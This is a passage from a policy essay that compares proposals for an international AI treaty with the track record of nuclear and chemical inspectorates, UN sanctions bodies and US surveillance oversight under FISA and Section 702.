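Other advocates would give the same powers to different bodies. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 treaty for a global compute cap is closest to the MIRI draft. It bans training above an agreed amount of compute and protects whistleblowers, but leaves the enforcing agency to later negotiations. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues' 2025 "pause button" paper relies more on hardware: tamper-proof limits built into chips, licences to use the chips and caps on production. This approach would need fewer interviews and informants, but whoever controlled the licences could shut down other people's computers.

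The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from doing so. This would end the race without giving up the technology, but the consortium and its members would then have both the most powerful AI and the right to suppress competitors. The MIRI draft avoids that combination for as long as its ban lasts.

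Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also favours a monopoly, but treats dictatorship as one of the main problems to solve. It proposes a joint project partly to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The model is Intelsat, the organisation that many countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The proposal also tries not to lock in major decisions. It is uncertain whether shared ownership would restrain the leading country, because a satellite network never gave any of its owners the means to overpower the others.

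*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and three co-authors, has the most developed system of appeal. It aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, first through national laws and regulators and then through an international safety commission, a joint research laboratory and a tribunal. The tribunal is separate from the commission, which answers Kant's objection better than the MIRI draft does. But the plan is arguably wrong about one-party states. Its first stage depends on regulators who can refuse powerful developers, and in China the ruling party controls the regulator, the courts and, when it wants to, the companies. A Chinese licensing law therefore could not restrain the party, though it might restrain a company.

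### What governments say

No government has endorsed anything like these texts. When Scher and colleagues republished their draft in July 2026, they wrote that the political will for it did not yet exist.

The United States objects most strongly to central control. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert control over AI, and he and Trump repeated the message at the UN a year later. Taken literally, this rules out both the older draft, with its fifteen-seat council, and the Multinational AGI Consortium. It less clearly rules out a bargain between two governments. But the November draft would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres with the right to refuse a training run, which the present administration seems very unlikely to accept.

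China is more willing to create an international body, but not one of this kind. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Chinese officials have described it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with developing countries. That work would not require inspections, so China's support for the organisation is little evidence that Beijing would let foreign officials interview Chinese scientists or visit sensitive sites.

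The United States and China have made some progress. They have a forum for talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions about AI. Scher and colleagues imagine a treaty emerging in stages, from joint declarations to information exchanges to limits that each side can verify. The two countries are still near the beginning of that process and have accepted no limit on training.

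The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect or punish. Guterres's call for a common framework and the appeal by 22 political leaders for controls on frontier AI go further. But General Assembly resolutions don't bind states in such matters, and the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council.

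*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses doubt that states would accept the monitoring a ban requires, and notes that plans for an international agency face some of the same obstacles as old plans to control atomic energy. It proposes a much smaller first step, bringing Chinese experts into existing AI safety forums. It also suggests that steering AI towards uses that favour defenders may be more feasible than restricting what it can do.

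If the two governments did change their minds, their present positions suggest they might accept a council of two, with a veto for each, far more readily than a court or a conference where every state had a vote. The United States objects to a global authority, and each country would want to keep its own secrets and its freedom to act. The easiest treaty to negotiate may therefore give the rest of the world the least protection.

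## The record of international inspectors and sanctions bodies

International officials have inspected nuclear sites since around 1960 and chemical plants since 1997, and the UN Security Council has frozen the assets of named individuals since about 2000. None of the bodies involved became a tyranny, though some did serious harm. Before these inspections and sanctions began, governments considered creating a much more powerful body but never did.

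### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch offered to give them up in exchange for international control. He proposed that an International Atomic Development Authority take over the dangerous parts of the field in every country. According to the text of his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would have:

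- owned or managed every atomic activity that could threaten world security;
- inspected and licensed all the others;
- held the sole right to do research on atomic explosives;
- brought the world's uranium and thorium under its control.

Baruch thought a monopoly would make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, any dangerous plant run by someone else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The Multinational AGI Consortium would have the same advantage.

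He also wanted punishment to be fast and certain. His list of offences ranged from possessing a bomb to "willful interference with the activities of the Authority", and he suggested prosecuting individuals as the Allies had at Nuremberg. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could block punishment in the Security Council. Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a violator, because there would be little time to respond. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Advocates of an AI treaty now make much the same argument about illegal training runs.

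Baruch said little about what would restrain the Authority itself. He said its plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world, its staff would come from many countries, and it would interfere as little as possible in national economies. He did not mention a court, an appeal, or a way to remove the people in charge. But he offered the speech as a basis for discussion, and a finished charter might have included all three.

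The Soviet Union refused the plan, and its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned it as a device for preserving the American atomic monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He had some grounds for this, because the United States would stop making bombs and hand over its knowledge only once the system of control was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected any weakening of the veto and later turned down the proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to move the talks to technical questions, where agreement looked easier, but the Americans kept the focus on the veto.

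On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report that included the ban on vetoes. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further. The following March, Gromyko (1947), in *Statement by the Soviet Representative on the Security Council*, argued that an authority with such powers could interfere without limit in a country's economic life, and that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority that would run it. Today's critics of an AI treaty make very similar arguments, although Gromyko was speaking for one of the most repressive governments in history.

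A better draft of Baruch's plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council's system, where he could protect himself with a veto. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether the Authority would have become oppressive, and better evidence that a great power will not accept punishment it cannot veto.

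### What nuclear inspectors may see

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate that governments set up in 1957, is much weaker. It cannot punish a country that breaks its agreement, but its 35-nation board can report the country to the Security Council, where the veto still applies. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open.

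For decades, nuclear inspectors mainly checked what governments declared to them. Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploited this while inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with far greater powers discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no right to enter.

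The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that its board approved as a model in 1997.

| | Ordinary safeguards agreement | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What a state must report | Nuclear material and the facilities that handle it | Also uranium mines, related research, and the manufacture of key equipment such as centrifuges |
| Where inspectors can go | Agreed points in declared facilities; elsewhere only through a "special inspection" with the state's consent | Anywhere on a nuclear site, and some places outside it to settle questions or take environmental samples |
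| Usual notice | 24 hours to a week | 24 hours, or two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting |

Even under the protocol, inspectors may not mechanically check every item in a country's reports, and a state can restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets. They cannot read a scientist's letters or force her to answer questions. The protocol is also voluntary. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026) calls it "indispensable" for assurance that a country has no undeclared material, but Iran has never ratified it and stopped applying it in February 2021.

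The IAEA's safeguards operation is small. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field, at over 1,300 sites. Its inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to NEI Magazine, or about 38 inspectors worldwide on an average day. Its regular budget for safeguards is less than €200 million a year. Some states with very little nuclear material still have an old type of agreement that limits inspections, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about those states.

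The International Atomic Energy Agency's strongest power, the special inspection, has proved hard to use. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An inspectorate that depends on consent may lose the access it already has if it presses a government it suspects.

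### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, according to the IAEA director general's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

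In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board asked for an account of its uranium. American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February 2026. By June the agency was inspecting the Bushehr nuclear power plant again, but had no access to any other declared facility.

Before the first attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Its inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms. The agency no longer knows how much is left or where it is. In February 2026, its analysts saw regular traffic in commercial satellite images of the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. They asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that the site had come under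 illegal attack. The agency also does not know the exact location of one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants.

The IAEA's board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, and the opponents included Russia and China, which can veto any action by the council, as The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports. After the previous referral, in 2006, the council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The agency had no more power in 2006 than it has now, but Russia and China were then willing to let the council act.

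By November the agency was asking only for "incremental steps" towards the return of its inspectors, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war was over for good and Iran's conditions were met. He said the agency probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The accusation is convenient for Iran, but it isn't absurd, because an honest inspector's report on a bombed enrichment plant would be useful to anyone planning to bomb it again. Iranian officials have also accused the agency of leaking the names of scientists who were later assassinated. They have published no convincing proof, but a treaty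 that kept records on AI researchers would attract the same suspicion.

Under the MIRI draft, too, inspectors report and states can attack on their own judgement. In Iran, inspectors lost most of their access because of the attacks. The attacks may still have slowed the nuclear programme enough to outweigh that loss. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. But if Iran had been hiding illegal AI chips instead of uranium, other governments would now have very little idea how many had survived.

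### Chemical weapons inspectors and their director

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has enforced the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. By July 2023, its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapon that member states had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all.

It also has greater powers on paper. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any public or private place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council, taken within twelve hours, can stop an inspection in advance. In the MIRI draft, a single council member's objection would be enough to stop one.

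The Chemical Weapons Convention limits how intrusive inspections can be through its rules on managed access. The inspected state may remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present. It can ask inspectors to pick rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. It may also take account of its own constitutional rules on searches. In the United States, an owner who doesn't consent can insist on a warrant. These rules address how to protect confidentiality and constitutional rights during inspections, which the MIRI articles leave to each country. American law goes further and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the convention does not allow.

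Nobody knows how well these rules would work, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have worried about revealing their intelligence sources, finding nothing, or being challenged in return. They had reason to request one in Syria, which joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had continued to drop chemical weapons on its own people. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation, a mild penalty for such attacks.

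The victim of the OPCW's best-known abuse of power was its own director, José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat whom members had re-elected without opposition in 2000. He was trying to persuade Iraq to join the convention, which would have brought OPCW inspectors to Baghdad while the American government was building its case for war. The United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded his removal. On 22 April 2002 a special conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani has always maintained that Iraq was the real reason, and American officials denied it.

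He took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which settles employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal set aside his dismissal and awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 in damages. The judges reasoned that if member states could end a director's term whenever they liked, international officials would be exposed to political pressure. By then his successor had been running the OPCW for about a year.

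The judgment was in Bustani's favor, but the United States still got a new director. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body's director would have even less protection than Bustani, because the council's two founding members could recall the director without having to persuade 48 countries.

### Spying through the UN mission in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) was the most powerful weapons inspectorate of the twentieth century. The Security Council created it in 1991 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Its teams had the right to enter any site without notice, question officials and fly over the country. Iraq had just lost a war, and the council would not lift sanctions until the inspectors were satisfied.

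UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical weapons agent in Iraq. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that no stockpiles had remained. Inspections and sanctions had apparently worked much better than most governments believed at the time.

UNSCOM had no intelligence service and few staff of its own. Governments lent it inspectors, equipment and information, which it had good reason to accept because Iraq was deceiving it. By the later 1990s it was intercepting Iraqi radio traffic to learn how officials hid evidence of weapons. The security forces that hid the evidence also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could also help somebody find him.

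In March 1999 Barton Gellman of The Washington Post reported that for about three years American intelligence had hidden its own devices in the system UNSCOM used to monitor Iraqi sites, and had listened to the Iraqi military without telling the mission's leaders. Scott Ritter, a chief inspector who resigned in 1998, made related accusations. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use the inspections for their own purposes, including learning Saddam's movements. Ekéus's successor, Richard Butler, denied allowing any spying.

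Most of this evidence is testimony or comes from unnamed officials, so the details may be wrong. But the central claim is fairly convincing, because people who had run the inspections said what Iraq had been saying for years.

In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days after Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating. UNSCOM's inspectors left just beforehand and never returned. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees, to make them less dependent on governments. The MIRI draft would move AI inspection in the other direction. Its American and Chinese inspectors could do openly much of what the United States apparently had to do in secret in Iraq.

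### Sanctions without a hearing

Inspectors deal mostly with states, but the Security Council has also punished individuals. From 1999 it kept a list of people and organisations it linked to the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Every UN member had to freeze the assets of anyone on the list and, from 2002, stop them from travelling. A committee of diplomats from the council's fifteen members added names by consensus, often relying on secret intelligence. Those listed got no hearing and saw no evidence, and the sanctions had no end date.

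Youssef Nada, an Italian-Egyptian businessman, lived in Campione, an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres inside Switzerland. The travel ban barred him from crossing Swiss territory, so he could hardly leave the town for nearly six years. Swiss investigators dropped their case against him in 2005 for lack of evidence, but his name stayed on the list until 2009. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2012 that Switzerland had violated his right to private and family life.

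The UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its terrorism sanctions list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets within days. He denied any part in terrorism. Since no court could hear a case against the Security Council, he challenged the European regulation that carried out its decision. The European Court of Justice ruled for him in September 2008. It held that the EU had to respect fundamental rights even when obeying a UN resolution, though it did not claim any power over the Security Council. It found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights by giving him no reasons and no chance to reply.

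The judges left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the accusations, considered his answer, and kept his assets frozen. In July 2013 the court ruled for him again, this time on the substance, because European authorities needed solid evidence for at least one of their reasons and had none. The UN committee had already taken him off the list in October 2012, after eleven years.

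The 2008 judgment frightened governments because other courts might also begin to cancel UN sanctions. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. The first, a Canadian judge named Kimberly Prost, started work in 2010. She collected information from governments, questioned the person concerned and gave the committee her opinion. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days, unless the committee agrees unanimously to keep the name or one of its members takes the case to the full council.

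About seven in ten of the petitions the office has completed ended with a removal from the list. This suggests that the committee had been keeping many people under sanctions without a reason that withstood independent review. It does not show that most of the list was mistaken, because people with strong cases are probably the most likely to apply.

The Ombudsperson was not a court and could not force a government to show her its secret evidence. Her office covered only the sanctions list for al-Qaeda and, later, Islamic State. One of her successors, Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, resigned in 2021 after complaining that the office lacked independence. Kadi's most effective protection came from judges outside the UN, who could tell European governments not to carry out its orders.

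Supporters of an AI treaty might find that kind of protection hard to tolerate. A national court might decide that the treaty's officials had too little evidence to bar a scientist from her field or freeze a company's chips. Someone who believes that one illegal training run could kill everyone would see that court as a dangerous loophole. But if the drafters ruled out such court review, the next person in Kadi's position would have no way to appeal.

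### Why a stronger inspectorate might behave differently

In all these cases, inspectors missed weapons or lost access much more often than they mistreated anyone. Where there was abuse, a powerful government was usually behind it, and the people harmed had no remedy until a court or tribunal outside the body's own command provided one. The obvious solutions to these two problems conflict, because an inspectorate that can force its way into a suspected site needs money, intelligence and military backing from strong states, and those states will expect something in return.

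This record comes from bodies that governments deliberately kept weak. Baruch's Authority, the one design with great power and no veto, was never created, so nobody knows how its managers would have treated a country that displeased them after twenty years of owning the world's uranium. UNSCOM and the sanctions committee, the two bodies with the most coercive power behind them, also have the worst records of misuse, which may be significant. Two cases are too few to prove that power was the cause, and both bodies dealt with people whom the leading states already regarded as enemies. Still, the two cases give little support to the view that a stronger inspectorate would be as harmless as the IAEA.

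Uranium and nerve agents leave physical traces, so inspectors can learn a lot from swabs. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, take the IAEA and the OPCW as models for controlling AI chips, and the comparison is reasonable for large data centres. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that distributed training might force inspectors to watch even fairly small data centres, and policing research would mean questioning people. The nearest precedent in this history for assessing what a particular researcher knows or intends is the sanctions committee, whose members judged named people on secret information and were often wrong.

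## The record of surveillance oversight in the United States

The UN sanctions committee judged a few hundred people on secret evidence. National intelligence agencies keep files on far more people. The American agencies are unusually well documented because courts, congressional committees and leakers have repeatedly published what they did. Since the 1970s, the United States has tried to control secret surveillance with a special court, internal auditors, an independent board and laws that expire. A treaty that monitored AI researchers would need similar controls.

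### The Church Committee

In December 1974 Seymour Hersh of The New York Times reported that the CIA, whose job is to spy abroad, had been spying on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The next month the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church of Idaho to investigate all the intelligence agencies. Its final report, published in April 1976, describes decades of domestic spying:

- The CIA opened nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973.
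- The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies between 1947 and 1975.
- Army intelligence kept files on about 100,000 Americans.
- The FBI at one point had a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.

The FBI also tried to break up political groups. In a set of programmes called COINTELPRO, agents wrote anonymous letters to ruin marriages and get people sacked. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King a letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself, along with recordings from his hotel rooms.

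Much of this began with a purpose that sounded reasonable. The FBI investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years to find out whether communists were influencing it. A report from the first year concluded that the NAACP tended to avoid them, and nothing the FBI found later contradicted this. Mission creep on this scale happened in an established democracy, under presidents of both parties.

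The committee could demand secret documents, but a group of anti-war burglars had found evidence before it did. In March 1971 they broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed its files to newspapers and members of Congress. The FBI shut down COINTELPRO the following month.

Congress created permanent intelligence committees in both houses, and in 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The act requires a court order for most spying on foreign agents inside the United States, and it set up a secret court to issue the orders.

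### A court that hears only the government

The surveillance court has eleven federal judges, all chosen by the Chief Justice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes an ordinary application. The Attorney General approves it, and an official swears to the facts. A judge must then find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the phone, account or place the government wants to watch. The target knows nothing about the case and has no lawyer in it.

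Between 1979 and 2012 the government made more than 33,900 applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which refused 11. This doesn't prove critics' claim that the court is a rubber stamp, because the figure counts only final applications. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told senators in 2013 that officials often change or drop a request after learning that a judge is likely to refuse it. Over three months that year, the court's questions led to substantial changes in 24.4 percent of cases. Walton also pointed out that judges turned down only 5 of 13,593 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012, about the same proportion.

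The court can also approve a plan a few weeks after refusing it. In February 2025 it rejected a plan to collect intelligence on drug trafficking because two agencies' rules did not protect Americans strictly enough. It approved the plan in April after the government had amended the rules, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence. The two decisions show that the court examines the plans it receives, but an approval rate would barely reflect this.

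The judges depend on the government to tell them the truth, which is more worrying. In 2016 and 2017 four different judges approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email. The inspector general also examined 25 other applications and found mistaken or unsupported facts in every one, although the department judged nearly all the errors too small to affect the outcome.

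Locke Step argues in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, that court orders have value even though the judges missed every error. Step reasons that the inspector general could count the errors only because officials had sworn to a written application that someone could check line by line. That seems right. An AI treaty that made inspectors write down their grounds for questioning a scientist would leave evidence for a later investigation, even if the first judge believed everything they wrote.

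### The phone records programme

Shortly after the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to listen to some international calls without a warrant and to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records listed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. New York Times journalists exposed the warrantless listening in December 2005, but the bulk collection stayed secret for much longer.

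From May 2006, the NSA's bulk collection of phone records rested on an order of the surveillance court. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that everybody's phone records were relevant because analysts could not know in advance which ones they would need. The court accepted this, but no judge wrote an opinion explaining why until August 2013. Almost nobody outside the government could have guessed from the statute's public text that the court interpreted it this way. Officials enforcing a ban on AI research could stretch a word like "related" in the same way.

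The court allowed analysts to search only for numbers that they had good reason to connect with terrorism. In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers learned that the NSA was automatically checking new records against a list of about 17,800 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met this standard. Walton wrote that the safeguard "has never functioned effectively". For several months he made the NSA seek approval for each search, but he let the collection continue, and his ruling stayed secret too.

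Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents in 2013. On 5 June The Guardian published a court order requiring part of the phone company Verizon to hand over all its call records every day. Three months earlier, Senator Ron Wyden had publicly asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not do so "wittingly". Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was false, but Senate secrecy rules kept him from saying so.

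The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to classified files, then reviewed the programme. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The phone records had helped identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him without them. Three of its five members also concluded that the statute did not authorise the programme. A federal appeals court reached the same conclusion in May 2015.

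The next month Congress banned bulk collection. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to ask the court for the records connected with a particular number. Congress also told the court to appoint outside lawyers in important cases so that judges could hear a second view. The smaller phone programme also worked badly. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records because it had received some it had no right to, and it closed the programme early in 2019. The board later found that the programme had cost $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports.

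### Searching for Americans in a database of foreigners

Section 702 of FISA allows the surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) describes the section, added in 2008, as a way to legalise the wiretapping that had begun after the 2001 attacks. Once a year, the surveillance court reviews the kinds of intelligence the government wants and the rules for handling it, but the judges do not approve each target. Intelligence officers choose the targets by email address or phone number, and American companies must hand over the targets' messages. In 2025 there were about 350,000 targets.

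Under Section 702, if a woman in Ohio writes to a surveillance target in Karachi, the government can store her message in a database without a warrant because she is not the target. Officials can later search the database for her name, also without a warrant, and most of the argument over Section 702 is about these searches. The FBI holds messages from only about 3 percent of the targets, but it has searched them for Americans far more often than the other agencies have searched their own data.

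The figures for 2020 to 2022 come from an earlier edition of ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, and the later ones from the 2026 edition.

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans | Main changes to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Staff must choose to include Section 702 data; lawyers must approve batches of 100 or more searches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | New guidance, yearly training, extra approval for sensitive names such as politicians and journalists |
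| 2023 | 57,094 | Procedures for dealing with staff who break the rules |
| 2024 | 5,518 | New law requires a written reason, prior approval and an audit of every search |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

These figures count different search terms, so one person with several email addresses may be counted many times. If one term in a batch concerns an American, FBI systems count the whole batch. About 1.9 million of the 2021 searches came from one investigation, in which the FBI was looking for possible victims of foreign hackers. Even without those, the number fell by nearly 90 percent in 2022.

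An April 2022 ruling by the court, released in May 2023, describes more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, according to Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. They included searches for crime victims, people suspected of joining the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and people arrested during the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, according to McBrien (2023), *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse*. Eddington (2023), in *Time to end the FBI's FISA follies*, reports that from late 2016 to early 2020 one FBI office searched for people named in local homicide reports, including witnesses and relatives of the dead.

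One analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying the campaign was a target of foreign influence, according to Anchorage Daily News (2023). Justice Department reviewers found enough evidence of foreign ties for only eight of the search terms. In June 2022, after the FBI had tightened its rules, an analyst improperly searched for a US senator's surname, according to NTD's *FBI Wrongly Searched Surveillance Data for US Senator's Name, Court Finds* (2023).

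The Justice Department's own reviewers found many of these searches and reported them to the court. EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023) notes that the court approved the FBI's revised procedures but warned that it might "substantially" limit the number of FBI staff with access. That warning and the fear that Congress would let the law expire probably explain much of the improvement. Some of the most effective changes were simple. Before 2021, a search could include Section 702 data by default, so some staff searched Americans' messages without realising it.

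According to the government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), 98.9 percent of the FBI searches that reviewers checked now follow the rules. At that rate, about 80 searches in 2025 would have been improper. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that the official counts are incomplete, citing press reports of a secret 2026 ruling in which the surveillance court criticised agencies for using filters to pick out Americans' messages without logging this as a search. The true number of improper searches is unknown because, if the reports are accurate, auditors could have checked every logged search and still missed the unlogged ones.

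In 2024 Congress expanded the law, adding drug trafficking to the subjects on which agencies may collect intelligence and widening the range of companies that must help them. Even the strictest reform before Congress would protect only Americans and permanent residents. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) infers that the government could still search for everybody else without a warrant. Under the MIRI draft, American officials could question foreign researchers, and most of the people under surveillance would be in the less protected group.

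### What happened when Section 702 expired

Congress has always given Section 702 an end date, and the 2024 law set it at 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted to extend it by 18 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026). Members of both parties wanted the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, notes that the House had approved this rule twice before.

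Congress first gave itself ten more days (Guariglia, 2026, *Keep Pushing*). On 30 April it agreed to about six more weeks. Wyden let that extension pass only after leaders of the Senate intelligence committee promised to ask for the court's 17 March ruling to be published, according to The Washington Times (2026). He told the Senate that the ruling had found "serious violations of Americans' constitutional rights" (Congressional Record, 2026).

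The House had already voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 for three years, but its bill also banned a central bank digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. On 11 June the House rejected even a three-week extension, and Section 702 lapsed the next day.

Concern for privacy only partly explains that last vote. House Democrats had refused any extension unless Trump withdrew Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting Director of National Intelligence, according to Locke Step. Nineteen Republicans voted no because the bill did not require a warrant. A deadline gives a legislature bargaining power, but members may use it for purposes other than protecting privacy.

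Surveillance continued after the law lapsed because its transitional rules keep existing court orders in force until they expire, and the court had approved another year of collection on 17 March. The Brennan Center therefore puts the real deadline in March 2027, and companies must hand over messages until then. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not caused a substantial drop in collection.

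Unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the orders expire. But in June two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap. Clayton and two other officials want Congress to renew the law before Democrats take control in January, when a warrant rule would be more likely, according to Mother Jones. By 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to add a renewal to the annual defence bill.

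The handling of the 17 March ruling shows how a government can delay a safeguard it cannot abolish. The 2024 law gives officials 180 days to review important rulings for release. For this ruling, that period ended in mid-September, but the ruling was still secret in late October, while the administration was asking Congress to renew the law at issue in it.

### An oversight board without a quorum

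The oversight board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. No more than three members may come from one party. Besides its report on phone records, it published a study of Section 702 in September 2023. In it, the three Democratic members recommended that the FBI get court approval before reading the results of searches for Americans, and the two Republican members disagreed. A similar proposal failed in the House in April 2024 in a 212–212 tie.

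On 27 January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democrats. One seat was already vacant, leaving one Republican. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The law that set up the board does not say when a president may remove its members, which complicated their case. Walton, by then hearing cases in an ordinary federal court, ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful because Congress had meant the board to be independent. In July an appeals court suspended his ruling while it considered the government's appeal.

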